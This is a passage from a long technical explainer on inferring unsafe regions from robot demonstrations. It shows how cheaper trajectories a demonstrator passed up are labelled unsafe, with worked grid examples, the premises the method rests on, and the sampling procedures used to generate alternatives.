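# Inferring Unsafe Trajectories from Cheaper Alternatives a Demonstrator Passed Up

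## Learning an unknown constraint from safe demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert instead of being programmed by hand. Most methods infer the expert's goal. A smaller group infers the expert's constraints, meaning the places, postures or speeds that the expert avoids in every task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) defines the version of this problem that grew out of reinforcement learning as inferring, from demonstration data, the implicit constraints that expert agents adhere to.

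Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, illustrate the problem with an autonomous car that has to avoid the scene of an accident, whatever journey it is making. Suppose the car has no map of the scene, only recordings of drivers who got past it without a collision. The car has to infer from these recordings where it must not go.

The 2018 paper introduced a method that searches for lower-cost trajectories than the expert's and treats them as unsafe because the expert passed them up. The method uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a 2019 conference paper replaced the grid with a shape of known form and unknown parameters, such as a box. The journal version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), combines the grid and parametric approaches.

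The paper relates its approach to earlier work, including a 2016 method by Li and Berenson that looks for constrained regions around a single demonstration. *Implicit Communication in a Joint Action* (Knepper, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2017) studies how surprising behaviour prompts an onlooker to infer the fact behind it. For example, a driver might surprise an onlooker by leaving a clear, straight road for a side street.

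*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, also infers that cheaper trajectories the demonstrator passed up are unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) makes the same inference using a learned model of how the robot moves and a neural network for the constraint.

### The forward problem

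The forward problem is the one the expert solves. The most car-like vehicle in Chou and colleagues' experiments is the Dubins' car, a standard model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its *state* consists of two numbers for position and one for heading. Its *control* is a single number, the rate of turn, which must stay between −1 and 1. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the control; here the position moves along the heading and the heading changes at the rate of turn. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states and controls in a drive. The dynamics exclude many paths that one could draw on a map. For instance, at speed 1 and a turning rate of at most 1, the car cannot follow a circle of radius less than 1.

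A task consists of a start, a goal and a *cost* c(ξ), the number that the expert is trying to keep low. For the Dubins' car it is the time the drive takes. The expert looks for the trajectory with the lowest cost that meets these conditions:

- ξ obeys the dynamics and the control limits. Every task shares this condition, and the learner (the program that studies the recordings) knows it.
- ξ begins at the start and ends at the goal. This differs from task to task, and the learner knows it too.
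- ξ never enters the *unsafe set* A. Every task shares this condition, and the learner does not know it.

A need not be a set of states. It is a set of points in a *constraint space*, and a known function φ maps each state and control to a point in that space. In the accident example, φ keeps the car's position and drops its heading, because hitting the wreck is unsafe whichever way the car is pointing. In another example from Chou and colleagues, a robot on hilly ground slips wherever the slope is too steep. In this case, φ maps each position to the steepness of the ground at that position, the constraint space is a line of steepness values, and A is every value from 0.05 upwards. The learner knows that safety depends on steepness but has to infer the 0.05 threshold.

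A trajectory is unsafe if φ lands in A at one or more time steps. In discrete time, only the recorded points count, so a demonstration can be safe even if the straight line between two consecutive points cuts through the unsafe set. This happens in some demonstrations in two of the 2018 experiments. The method also extends to rules that a trajectory breaks only by staying in a region for several steps in a row.

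There is also a small technical condition on A. A shortest path round an obstacle runs along its edge. If the edge were forbidden, any safe path round the obstacle could be made slightly shorter, so no shortest path would exist. Chou and colleagues therefore assume in the journal version that the safe set is compact, which for ordinary spaces means that it is bounded and includes its own edge.

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that meets all three conditions at close to the lowest possible cost. If ξ* is the cheapest safe trajectory for the task, a demonstration ξ satisfies

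c(ξ*) ≤ c(ξ) ≤ (1 + δ) c(ξ*)

for some δ of zero or more. With δ = 0.1 and a best safe drive of ten minutes, a drive of up to eleven minutes qualifies. Demonstrations that satisfy the inequality are *near-optimal within δ*, and when δ is zero the expert has found the optimum.

Newer papers tend to formulate the same problem slightly differently. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the expert maximises a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The constraint is a function of state and control that must stay at or below zero, so the unsafe set is where that function is positive. The larger difference is that their learner is given the reward but not the dynamics, and must estimate the dynamics as well as the constraint from the demonstrations.

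### The inverse problem

The learner has to recover A from demonstrations, possibly of quite different tasks. It is also given the cost function, the dynamics, the control limits and each task's start and goal.

Because A is common to all the tasks, the learner can pool what the demonstrations reveal about it. A driver crossing town from west to east and another going from north to south have different goals and perhaps different cost functions, but both have to get round the same wreck. Once the learner has A, it can plan a journey that nobody demonstrated. Earlier methods like Li and Berenson's start from a single trajectory or a single task, so their conclusions are local to it.

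The 2018 method makes the search finite by dividing the constraint space into G cells and labeling each cell 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A candidate unsafe set is then a string of G ones and zeros. Each demonstration forces a 0 on every cell that contains one of its points. The grid only approximates the true unsafe set unless every cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

### The contrast with inverse reinforcement learning

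Constraint learning is similar to inverse reinforcement learning, but with the known and the unknown swapped. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Constraint learning takes the reward (or cost) function as given and infers the constraints, which inverse reinforcement learning treats as known.

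One could try to learn the constraint by assigning a large penalty to the accident scene and learning that penalty. Chou and colleagues object that this makes it unclear whether the expert moved as they did to avoid the penalty, to lower the real cost of the trip, or both, so they assume that the real cost is known.

The journal version gives an example of what can go wrong, set on a grid of three rows and eight columns. The start is in the bottom row, the goal is directly above it in the top row, and the whole middle row is unsafe except its leftmost square. The demonstrator goes four squares left, two up through the gap and four right, taking ten moves where a direct crossing would take two. Each move costs 1. Chou and colleagues then assign penalties to the middle row that would explain the detour: 9 on the square between start and goal, falling by 2 with each square away from it, to 3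 at the right-hand edge. Every shortcut then costs 11 and the detour costs 10, so the demonstration is the lowest-cost path.

If the robot starts in the bottom right corner instead, with the same goal, going round by the gap takes thirteen moves. Crossing at the right-hand edge takes five moves plus a penalty of 3, a total of 8, so the robot drives through the unsafe row. In a second example, with a box-shaped obstacle, the learner is even given the obstacle's exact position and has to find only the size of the penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.15 reproduces both demonstrations but still allows new paths that cut through the box.

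I would not read too much into the choice of penalties.

A penalty of 100 on every unsafe square would fit the same demonstration and would also keep the robot out of the middle row from the new start. But the demonstration is consistent with both 9 and 100, so a learner that settles on the first penalty that fits can't tell if it is too low. A hard constraint avoids this problem because it has no penalty size to estimate. However, the constraint learner needs to know the demonstrator's true cost function, which is a demanding requirement when the demonstrators are human drivers.

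### What safe demonstrations leave open

Ignoring cost, we can use the *version space* from machine learning to measure how much we learn from the fact that the demonstrations are safe. The version space is the set of all hypotheses that agree with the examples so far. Here, a hypothesis is a possible unsafe set and the examples are trajectories. Before the first demonstration, any of the G cells may be safe or unsafe independently of the others, so the version space contains 2^G possible unsafe sets.

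Each newly visited cell halves that number, so demonstrations that visit V different cells leave 2^(G−V) possibilities. On a road map of 100 cells, a handful of drives that together cover 40 cells leave 2^60 possibilities, about a billion billion. Any unvisited cell is safe in exactly half of these and unsafe in the other half.

One of these candidates marks every cell the drivers did not visit as unsafe. A car using it would never hit the wreck, but it could use only the cells the drivers had used, and from a new address it might have no legal move. Another candidate, which also fits every recording, marks no cell as unsafe, so a car using it would plan its route straight through the accident.

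More demonstrations do not solve this problem. Suppose the accident scene covers four cells and the experts eventually drive over all the other 96. Sixteen candidate unsafe sets remain, including the empty set, because a safe demonstration can only show that a cell is safe. Knowing the shape of the unsafe set does not help by itself either. If the learner knows that the obstacle is a box of unknown size and position, a small enough box still fits into any gap between the recorded points, so the learner cannot tell which gap contains it.

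Trajectories that enter the unsafe set would give the learner direct evidence of danger, but somebody would have to produce them. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to much of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, where the learner often explores its environment during training and may break the constraint. Their main point of comparison, a 2024 method called ICSDICE, avoids exploration but needs a second set of recordings from policies that may have violated the constraint. Neither approach is attractive for a car near an accident scene.

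A person looking at the map would probably still suspect the four empty cells in the middle of all that traffic, because they assume drivers would have gone through them if nothing had been in the way. The known cost lets the learner make that assumption precise. If a driver wanted to save time but took the long way round, they had some reason not to take the short one. On a 25-cell grid in the 2018 paper, four safe demonstrations alone leave 256 possible unsafe sets. Adding the lower-cost trajectories that the demonstrator passed up reduces that number to three.

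## Why a cheaper path not taken counts as unsafe

A driver who passes up a shorter road may have had a reason other than danger. There might have been a parcel to collect on the longer road, or mud on the shorter one. Chou and colleagues exclude explanations like these in the way they set up the problem. Written out as separate premises, their assumptions are:

1. The demonstrator minimises the same cost that the learner uses.
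2. The demonstrator finds the cheapest safe trajectory, or comes within δ of it.
3. The learner's list of other restrictions is complete, so nothing except the unsafe set and the known constraints limited the demonstrator's choice.
4. The learner correctly predicts which alternatives were possible and what each would have cost.
5. One fixed constraint holds across all the tasks, and every demonstration obeys it.

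A *cheaper alternative* is a trajectory for the same task that obeys every known constraint and has a strictly lower cost than the demonstration. If the premises hold and the demonstration is optimal, every cheaper alternative enters the unsafe set somewhere.

### The proof

Take δ to be zero. Let ξ be the demonstration and ξ′ a cheaper alternative, so that

c(ξ′) < c(ξ).

Now suppose that ξ′ never enters the unsafe set A.

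- The learner has checked that ξ′ obeys the dynamics and the control limits and that it starts and ends in the right places. By premise 4, these checks are correct.
- By premise 3, the only other thing that could have ruled ξ′ out is A, and we have supposed that ξ′ avoids A. So ξ′ was a safe trajectory that the demonstrator could have taken.
- By premises 1 and 2, the demonstrator took the cheapest safe trajectory, so c(ξ) ≤ c(ξ′).

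This contradicts the first inequality, so ξ′ must enter A at least once. Zhang and colleagues use the same contradiction to prove a version of this result for short stretches of a demonstration.

When δ is greater than zero, the last step only gives c(ξ) ≤ (1 + δ) c(ξ′), and the contradiction needs a larger gap in cost:

c(ξ′) < c(ξ) / (1 + δ).

If a drive took eleven minutes and δ is 0.1, any alternative that would have taken less than ten minutes is unsafe. One that would have taken ten and a half minutes might be safe. If the demonstrator did worse than δ allows, some of the learner's conclusions will be false.

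The proof holds even if the demonstration is unsafe. Suppose a driver cuts through the accident scene and gets there faster than by any safe route. Any route faster than that one is also faster than every safe route, so it is unsafe too. The learner does need the demonstration to be safe to conclude that the cells the driver visited are safe.

The proof also doesn't show where ξ′ enters A, so the learner's *unsafe label* applies to the trajectory as a whole. Chou and colleagues count this as an advantage over some methods for safe exploration, which need a safe or unsafe label for each state. But a label on a whole trajectory can carry very little information.

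### One suspect or three

A vehicle moves on a grid with five columns and two rows, with cells written as (column, row). It can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. The cost of each step is its length, which is 1 for a horizontal or vertical step and about 1.41 for a diagonal one. The vehicle must get from (1,1) to (5,1). Cell (3,1) is unsafe, but the learner does not know this.

The straight path along row 1 costs 4 and goes through the unsafe cell. The cheapest detours take two diagonal steps and two horizontal ones, and cost 4.83. No other path costs less than 4.83, so the straight path is the only cheaper alternative, whichever of these detours the demonstrator chooses.

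Here are two possible demonstrations:

| | Demonstration A | Demonstration B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells between start and goal | (2,1), (3,2), (4,1) | (2,2), (3,2), (4,2) |
| Cost | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Unvisited cells on the straight path | (3,1) | (2,1), (3,1), (4,1) |
| Possible unsafe sets, using safety alone | 32 | 32 |
| Possible unsafe sets, adding the unsafe label | 16 | 28 |

Both demonstrations give the straight path the label "unsafe". With demonstration A, the driver has shown that every cell on that path except (3,1) is safe, so (3,1) must be unsafe. The 16 remaining sets of unsafe cells all include (3,1) and differ only in which of the four unvisited cells in row 2 they contain.

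After Demonstration B, any of (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1) could be unsafe. The label rules out the four sets in which all three are safe and leaves the other 28. Each of the three is unsafe in 16 of those 28, so the learner has no reason to identify (3,1) as unsafe rather than its neighbours.

A first label with n suspects removes one in 2^n of the remaining unsafe sets, or about one in a million when n is twenty.

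The learner could pick the smallest unsafe set that explains the demonstration. Liu and colleagues describe this as a popular way to choose between constraints that fit equally well. After demonstration B, this rule eliminates the sets that mark two or three cells on the straight path as unsafe, but the three single-cell sets remain tied.

Another demonstration can settle which cell is unsafe. Suppose a second driver goes from (2,1) to (4,1) by way of (3,2). Then (2,1) and (4,1) must be safe, so the unsafe label from demonstration B must apply to (3,1). Sometimes no such demonstration exists. In the 25-cell grid from the previous section, the three remaining candidate unsafe sets differ only in whether they include one, the other, or both of two cells. Chou and colleagues explain that no task has a cheaper alternative that goes through only one of those cells.

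Passing up a path that costs the same as the demonstration doesn't show that the path is unsafe. Six paths across the five-by-two grid cost 4.83. The four through (3,2) are safe, and the two through (3,1) are unsafe. A driver who took demonstration A passed up three safe paths and two unsafe ones, and needed no reason to do so because they had to pick one.

If the learner also labelled equal-cost paths unsafe, it would soon make mistakes. The path through (2,1), (3,2) and (4,2) differs from demonstration A only at (4,2), so the learner would infer that (4,2) is unsafe. It would label (2,2) unsafe by the same reasoning. Both cells are safe, and demonstration B passes through both.

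### A prohibition or a strong dislike

The first premise is that the demonstrator minimises the same cost that the learner uses. Suppose instead that (3,1) contains a pothole. The driver is allowed to drive over it, but dislikes doing so as much as driving an extra distance p. The straight path then has a cost of 4 + p for the driver, who takes the detour whenever p is more than 0.83.

The recording could be identical to demonstration A. A learner that uses path length as the cost will conclude that (3,1) is forbidden, and watching the same driver repeat the same task will not correct that conclusion.

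The difference between a prohibition and a dislike matters once the task changes. Suppose roadworks close (3,2), so that (3,1) is the only way across. A planner that treats the pothole there as a prohibition will find no route, although the driver would have put up with the bump. The opposite mistake is worse. If (3,1) contains a wreck and the planner has recorded it as a dislike worth 1, the planner will choose the straight path at a cost of 5 and drive into the wreck. This is a good reason to assume a prohibition when in doubt, although a robot that refuses too many tasks is not very useful.

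A driver may also care about something other than distance. Eight paths cross the grid in four moves, and a driver who only counts moves has no preference among them. The straight path is the shortest of the eight. If the driver happens to take any of the other seven, a learner that measures distance will label the straight path unsafe, even if the whole grid is safe.

With human demonstrators, this premise can be hard to believe. In one experiment by Chou and colleagues, a person uses a virtual reality controller to drag the end of a simulated seven-joint robot arm from place to place. The researchers ask the person to minimise the sum of the squared changes in the joint angles. People probably can't judge this sum by eye. The researchers allow for error by using only alternatives whose sum is less than 90% of the demonstration's. But that margin is meant for someone who minimises the right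 quantity imperfectly, rather than someone who minimises a different quantity, for example by moving the end of the arm in a straight line.

#### Why the method assumes a known cost

If both the cost function and the constraint were unknown, the learner could explain any detour without a constraint by choosing a cost function that the detour minimizes. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function partly because this kind of ambiguity makes it hard to learn a constraint that carries over between tasks with different cost functions.

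Liu and colleagues similarly justify the same assumption in inverse constrained reinforcement learning by noting that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations.

Assuming that the cost is known gives the learner a definite problem to solve, but the assumed cost may be wrong. Recent work still relies on this assumption. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) focuses on costs that sum the squared distances between consecutive states, and Zhang and colleagues list the known reward as a limitation of their method.

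#### What happens when the learner uses a penalty

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a constraint and a penalty with two paths. The shorter path earns a reward of 10 but passes through a state that the longer path, which earns 9, avoids. The expert always takes the longer path. A learner can explain this choice by forbidding the state or by giving it a penalty of slightly more than 1.

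Say the penalty is 1.5. The shorter path is then worth 8.5, which is less than 9, so the penalty reproduces the expert's choice. Now suppose the second path earns 8 in a new environment. The agent with the penalty switches to the shorter path, because 8.5 is more than 8, and goes through the state that the expert avoided. The agent with the constraint still takes the second path.

The journal version's comparison with inverse reinforcement learning depends on the same effect. It uses the three-row, eight-column grid from the previous section, where penalties of 3 to 9 on the middle row could account for a ten-move detour but still let the robot cross that row from a new start. Chou and colleagues give the problem an eleven-step time limit and a three-part reward. The learner knows that each move earns −1 and that exiting at the goal earns 12, and it has to infer the penalty on the unsafe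 cells.

They then move the goal instead of the start, and the robot crosses the unsafe row again.

To work for every task on this grid, a penalty has to be larger than the most moves that crossing the row could save. The safe route from the bottom right corner to the top right corner takes 16 moves and the direct one takes 2, so the penalty on the right-hand cell has to be more than 14. The original demonstration gives no evidence for that number, because crossing the row there would have saved at most 8 moves.

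Chou and colleagues report that, from the same demonstration, their method learns that all seven forbidden cells in the middle row are guaranteed to be unsafe. The demonstration alone supports this for only four of them: the cell between the start and the goal and the three to its left. For each of these four, a shortcut runs along the bottom row, up through that cell and back along the top row, and the demonstration already shows that every other cell on the shortcut is safe.

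A shortcut through any of the three middle cells on the right also uses cells in the top and bottom rows that the demonstrator never visited, and one of those could be what makes the shortcut unsafe. For instance, if the forbidden cells were the four on the left plus the bottom-row cell just to the right of the start, all the shortcuts would be unsafe even though the three middle cells on the right were safe.

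This affects the comparison because a robot that avoided only the four proven cells would also cross at the right-hand edge when it started from the bottom right corner. Demonstrating a drive from the bottom right corner to the top right corner instead would solve the problem. That drive covers both outer rows in full, so it proves that all seven cells are unsafe.

The second example in the comparison, with the box-shaped obstacle, does not depend on a grid. The obstacle extends from −2 to 2 in both directions. Given only that the obstacle is a box, the constraint learner recovers all four sides exactly from two demonstrations. The fixed penalty for entering the box still allowed unsafe paths. Chou and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the larger of the vehicle's two coordinates, but could not find any coefficient that reproduced the demonstrations.

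In both examples, a large enough penalty on the forbidden states would have kept the robot safe. But *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that for some problems, any reward function that inverse reinforcement learning returns can lead to unsafe behaviour.

This can happen with a limit on average risk. Suppose a driver may use a fast but risky road on at most half of all trips, and uses it on exactly half. A reward function that makes this mixture optimal must assign both roads equal value, since otherwise the driver would do better by always taking the more valuable one. But then taking the risky road on every trip is also optimal, which breaks the limit. The unsafe sets that Chou and colleagues study are absolute prohibitions, so this argument does not apply to them.

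### Restrictions missing from the learner's list

Suppose that every cell in the five-by-two grid is safe, but the driver has to collect a parcel at (3,2). Demonstration A is one of the cheapest ways to do this. A learner that isn't given the parcel requirement will label the straight path unsafe and infer that (3,1) is forbidden.

With information about the parcel, the learner would have treated the stop at (3,2) as part of the task. The straight path misses that stop, so it would not have counted as an alternative. No path through (3,2) costs less than demonstration A, so the learner would have inferred nothing about (3,1).

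The learner applies the unsafe set to every task, so one driver's detour to deliver a parcel makes every robot that uses the result mistakenly avoid (3,1). A later demonstration through (3,1) would expose the error, because no unsafe set would then be consistent with both the demonstrations and the label. But if all the recorded drivers are couriers on the same round, there may never be such a demonstration.

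The list of known restrictions matters a great deal in one experiment by Chou and colleagues. A simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has to fly around a box-shaped obstacle while keeping its rotation rates within certain limits. The learner knows about the obstacle and has to infer the limits. If the obstacle were missing from its list, the learner would label cheaper flights through the box unsafe. It would then have to conclude that each of those flights included an unsafe rotation rate, even if all the rates were within the limits.

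### Alternatives that were slower than they looked

Even with the right cost function and a complete list of restrictions, the learner has to calculate each alternative's cost. It never observes these trajectories, so it relies on its model of how the vehicle moves.

Suppose the driver minimises time and each unit of distance normally takes one minute. Cell (3,1) is soft ground, so the steps into and out of it take 1.5 minutes each. The straight path therefore takes 5 minutes and demonstration A takes 4.83. The driver has chosen the fastest route, and nothing about (3,1) is unsafe. But a learner that assumes the same speed everywhere predicts 4 minutes for the straight path, labels it unsafe and infers that (3,1) is the unsafe cell.

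The learner can also misclassify an impossible trajectory as possible. If its model allows the Dubins' car to turn more sharply than it really can, the learner may find a short route with a bend too tight for the car. It will then treat the fact that the driver didn't take that route as evidence of danger.

The 2018 method avoids these errors by assuming that the learner knows the true dynamics, and the 2025 work on active constraint learning makes the same assumption. Zhang and colleagues also use the true dynamics in their proof, but their learner generates alternatives with the model it estimated from the demonstrations. They acknowledge that the quality of these alternatives depends on how accurate the model is away from the demonstrations.

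The model has the least data about ground that drivers avoid. If every driver avoids the soft ground, the recordings contain no examples of driving on it, so the learner has no evidence that it is slow.

### A constraint that changes or that drivers ignore

The last premise lets the learner combine what it infers from different drives. Suppose there is a wreck at (3,1) on Monday, and a driver avoids it by taking demonstration B. This leaves (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1) as possibly unsafe. The wreck is gone by Tuesday, when a second driver goes from (2,2) to (4,1) through (3,1), at a cost of 2.41. No cheaper path exists for that task, so the second drive produces no unsafe labels.

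The learner assumes that the same constraint held on both days. Tuesday's drive shows that (3,1) and (4,1) are safe, so (2,1) is the only remaining candidate from Monday. The learner concludes that (2,1) is unsafe, although it was always safe.

A driver who ignores the constraint causes a more serious problem. Suppose the wreck is still there on Tuesday and the second driver squeezes past it. The recordings are the same as before, so the learner again infers that (2,1) is unsafe and (3,1) is safe. Both conclusions are wrong this time, and a robot that relies on them will plan a route through the wreck.

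On a grid, failures of the other four premises are less dangerous. They can cause the learner to label a safe path unsafe, but it still marks a cell safe only when a demonstration has visited it. Assuming a particular shape for the unsafe set weakens this protection. If the learner assumes a single box, for example, a false label in one place can force the box away from the real obstacle, and the learner may then mark the obstacle's true location as safe.

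*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that human experts do not always try to behave optimally or satisfy the constraints. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) proves performance and safety guarantees for the learned behaviour even when the expert is suboptimal, but it looks for one constraint that all the tasks share.

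How plausible it is that a constraint stays fixed depends on what the learner is trying to infer. In the hilly-terrain example, the limit on steepness depends on the robot's grip, so it should stay the same between journeys and may even apply to a different hill. An accident scene fits the assumption much less well, because somebody will eventually clear it.

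## How the cheaper alternatives are sampled

The inference only works if the learner has cheaper alternatives to label. On the 25-cell grid, Chou and colleagues could list every path that cost less than the demonstration. They could not do this for a car, which can steer in infinitely many ways. To find even one alternative, the learner has to choose controls that respect the car's limits, take it from the start to the goal and cost less than the expert's. Chou and colleagues call this "essentially a planning problem" and consider it the most difficult part of the method.

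A planner usually looks for one good route, but the learner needs thousands of different ones, because an alternative only gives information about the cells it passes through. Finding each one is easier, though, because it only has to be cheaper than the expert's route, not the best, and it can ignore the unsafe set. The learner can also start its search from the demonstration, which already obeys all the known constraints.

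### The set to sample

Suppose the demonstration ξ* is optimal and consists of T states, x₁ to x_T, with a control u_t between each state and the next. The cheaper alternatives to sample from are all trajectories ξ that obey the known constraints and have a lower cost than ξ*, c(ξ) < c(ξ*).

Each point in this set is a whole trajectory. For example, if a vehicle moves on a plane through ten positions, with two numbers for each position and two for each of the nine controls, its trajectory is a list of 38 numbers, or one point in a 38-dimensional space. The demonstration's cost equals the limit, so the demonstration lies on the edge of the set.

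In a smaller example, a vehicle moves from (0,0) to (4,0) in two steps, stopping at one waypoint. The control u_t is the step itself, so x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, and the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. No step may be longer than 2.5. (The simplest experiment in the 2018 paper has the same dynamics and cost, but more steps.) The demonstrator stops at (2,1), for a cost of 5 + 5 = 10.

Stopping at (a,b) instead would cost

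8 + 2[(a − 2)² + b²].

This is less than 10 whenever (a,b) is less than 1 away from (2,0). So, ignoring the limit on step length, the cheaper alternatives form a disc of radius 1 with the demonstrator's waypoint on its edge.

### Hit-and-run sampling

Chou and colleagues explore the set with an existing method called hit-and-run sampling:

1. Start at the demonstration.
2. Pick a random direction r. In trajectory space, a direction is a pattern of changes to all the waypoints and controls at once.
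3. Find the part of the line ξ + βr that lies inside the set, where ξ is the current trajectory and β is the distance moved.
4. Jump to a uniformly random point on that part of the line, record it as a sample, and go back to step 2.

In the two-step example, suppose the first direction is (0.6, −0.8). Starting from (2, 1), the line stays inside the disc from β = 0 to β = 1.6. If the sampler draws β = 0.5, it moves to the waypoint (2.3, 0.6), which has a cost of 8.9. The sampler then draws a new direction, such as (1, 0), along which β can range from −1.1 to 0.5, and repeats the process.

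As the number of samples grows, their distribution approaches uniform over the whole set of cheaper alternatives. This matters because a sampler that favoured one part of the set would miss the cells that only other alternatives reach. But uniformity is guaranteed only in the limit. Each sample starts from the previous one, so a short run can stay close to the demonstration.

Most of the work is in step 3, where the learner finds the ends of the line. Chou and colleagues use three variants of this step, depending on the dynamics and the cost function.

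### Linear dynamics and a quadratic cost

In the easiest case, the dynamics are linear (x_{t+1} = Px_t + Qu_t for fixed matrices P and Q) and the cost is quadratic (c(ξ) = ξᵀVξ, where V is a matrix of weights). The control limits are also convex, meaning that any control between two permitted ones is also permitted.

Leaving the dynamics aside for a moment, the trajectories that cost less than the demonstration fill an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval. A line through an ellipsoid crosses its surface twice, at the two values of β that solve

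(ξ + βr)ᵀ V (ξ + βr) = ξ*ᵀ V ξ*.

Multiplied out, this is an ordinary quadratic equation in β:

(rᵀVr) β² + 2(rᵀVξ) β + (ξᵀVξ − ξ*ᵀVξ*) = 0.

The learner can solve it with the usual formula, so finding both ends of the line takes very little computation.

The difficulty is that a random direction changes the states and controls independently. The resulting list of numbers will almost never be a trajectory that the vehicle could follow. Chou and colleagues repair it with a matrix D₁. With three states, the trajectory is the stacked list (x₁, u₁, x₂, u₂, x₃), and the matrix is

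```
        x₁  u₁  x₂  u₂  x₃
x₁   [  I   0   0   0   0  ]
u₁   [  0   I   0   0   0  ]
x₂   [  P   Q   0   0   0  ]
u₂   [  0   0   0   I   0  ]
x₃   [  0   0   P   Q   0  ]
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which copies an entry unchanged. Multiplying by D₁ keeps the first state and all the controls, and replaces every later state with the one the dynamics predict from the entries before it.

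The multiplication has to be repeated. Suppose the position is a single number, P and Q are both 1, and the sampler proposes (0, 1, 5, 1, 9). The vehicle starts at 0 and moves by 1, so its next position can't be 5. The first multiplication gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 6). The second state is now right, but the third is wrong because it was computed from the old 5. A second multiplication gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 2), which is correct, and further multiplications change nothing.

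In general, T − 1 multiplications turn any list into a trajectory that obeys the dynamics. The effect is the same as keeping the start and the controls and driving the vehicle forward from there. The learner builds this correction into the cost, so the set becomes

ξᵀ (D₁^(T−1))ᵀ V D₁^(T−1) ξ < ξ*ᵀ V ξ*.

The left-hand side is still quadratic in ξ, so the learner can find the ends of each line with the same formula as before.

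### Control limits and the goal

The ellipsoid does not account for the control limits, so the learner rejects any sample with a control out of range. Suppose the sampler in the two-step example moves from (2.3, 0.6) to (2.7, 0.6). The new waypoint costs 9.7, which is cheaper than the demonstration, but the first step would be 2.77 long and the limit is 2.5. The learner can't use this sample because the demonstrator could not have taken that path. About 46% of the points in the disc break the limit.

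Rejection sampling can waste many samples when there are many steps. If each of twenty controls had an independent 90% chance of being within its limits, only about 12% of samples would pass. The method also fails completely if the set of permitted controls has zero volume. For example, if every step had to have a length of exactly 2, a random sample would have no chance of satisfying the rule.

The start needs no check, because every corrected trajectory begins there. To make trajectories end at the goal x_g, Chou and colleagues add a penalty to the cost:

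c̃(ξ) = c(ξ) + α‖x_g − x_T‖²,

where α is a large number. The demonstration ends at the goal, so its own cost stays the same. A sample has to keep its penalised cost below the demonstration's, so if costs can't be negative, it must end within √(c(ξ*)/α) of the goal. In the simplest experiment α is 10¹⁰. For a demonstration that costs 10, this means that every sample ends within about 0.00003 of the goal.

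### Other convex costs

If the two-step vehicle minimised the total distance instead of the sum of squares, its cost would still be convex, meaning that a trajectory halfway between two others never has a higher cost than their average. With linear dynamics and convex control limits, the set then has no dents or gaps, so a line still enters it once and leaves it once.

There is no longer a formula for where this happens, so the learner solves

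c(ξ + βr) = c(ξ*)

numerically, using a root finder or a line search. A simple root finder would move outwards until the cost was too high, then keep halving the interval that contained the crossing. It has to evaluate the cost several times for every sample, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

### Sets with gaps and dents

The Dubins' car needs the third variant because its dynamics are not linear, so the set can contain two trajectories without containing the one halfway between them. For example, two drives of equal duration might start out pointing at the goal, with one swinging left before reaching it and the other following the mirror image of that path. Averaging their steering gives a straight drive of the same duration, which overshoots the goal.

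A line through a set like this may enter and leave it several times, so the learner uses a shrinking line search rather than just finding two ends. It sets an initial range for β, draws a value at random and tests whether the resulting trajectory is in the set. If so, it keeps the trajectory. If not, it replaces the endpoint on the same side of zero with the failed value and draws again.

Suppose the line is inside the set when β is between −1 and 0.5 and again between 3 and 4, and the initial range is −5 to 5. A first draw of 3.5 would take the sampler across the gap. A first draw of 2 would fail and shrink the range to −5 to 2, which puts the far segment out of reach until the sampler picks a new direction. The current trajectory is always at β = 0, so the range shrinks toward a point known to be in the set. In the Dubins' car experiments, the search stops when the range is shorter than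 10⁻¹⁰.

Chou and colleagues say that this version still converges to a uniform distribution but has a longer *mixing time*, the number of samples needed to get close to uniform. To help the samples spread out, they let the walk pass through trajectories that end within 0.01 of the goal, but keep only those that end within 0.001.

The learner doesn't need an equation for the dynamics if it has a simulator. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, sample sequences of controls, run each one through a simulator, and check the cost and end point as before. This lets them study a simulated robot arm pushing a block across a table, a task for which they have no closed-form dynamics.

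### Savings from stopping short

Allowing trajectories to miss the goal slightly creates a risk of false labels, because a path can be cheaper just by stopping early.

Suppose a Dubins' car drives straight for 4 units at speed 1, with no obstacles. The drive takes 4 units of time and is optimal. An alternative that bulges to one side by 0.03 takes about 0.0006 longer, but if it also stops 0.001 short, it saves 0.001. It then takes less time than the demonstration, so the learner labels it unsafe. If the bulge crosses into a cell that no demonstration has visited, the learner may wrongly conclude that the cell is unsafe.

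In the Dubins' car experiments, α is 1, so the penalty does little to prevent stopping short of the goal. Missing the goal by 0.001 adds a penalty of 0.000001, a thousandth of the time saved. In the two-step example, where α = 10¹⁰, any saving from stopping short is less than a billionth.

The damage is limited in practice. The cells in the main Dubins' car experiment are 0.5 wide, so a bulge of 0.03 matters only if the demonstration runs very close to the edge of a cell. A learner could avoid the problem by keeping only alternatives that are cheaper by more than the goal tolerance could explain.

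### Sampling short stretches

When a learner varies the whole demonstration, many states could be the reason an alternative is unsafe, so each unsafe label rules out few of the possible unsafe sets. For example, suppose an alternative has T states, its start and end are known to be safe, and each state in between lies in its own cell. If there are G cells in total, the label rules out at most 2^(G−T+2) of the 2^G possible sets.

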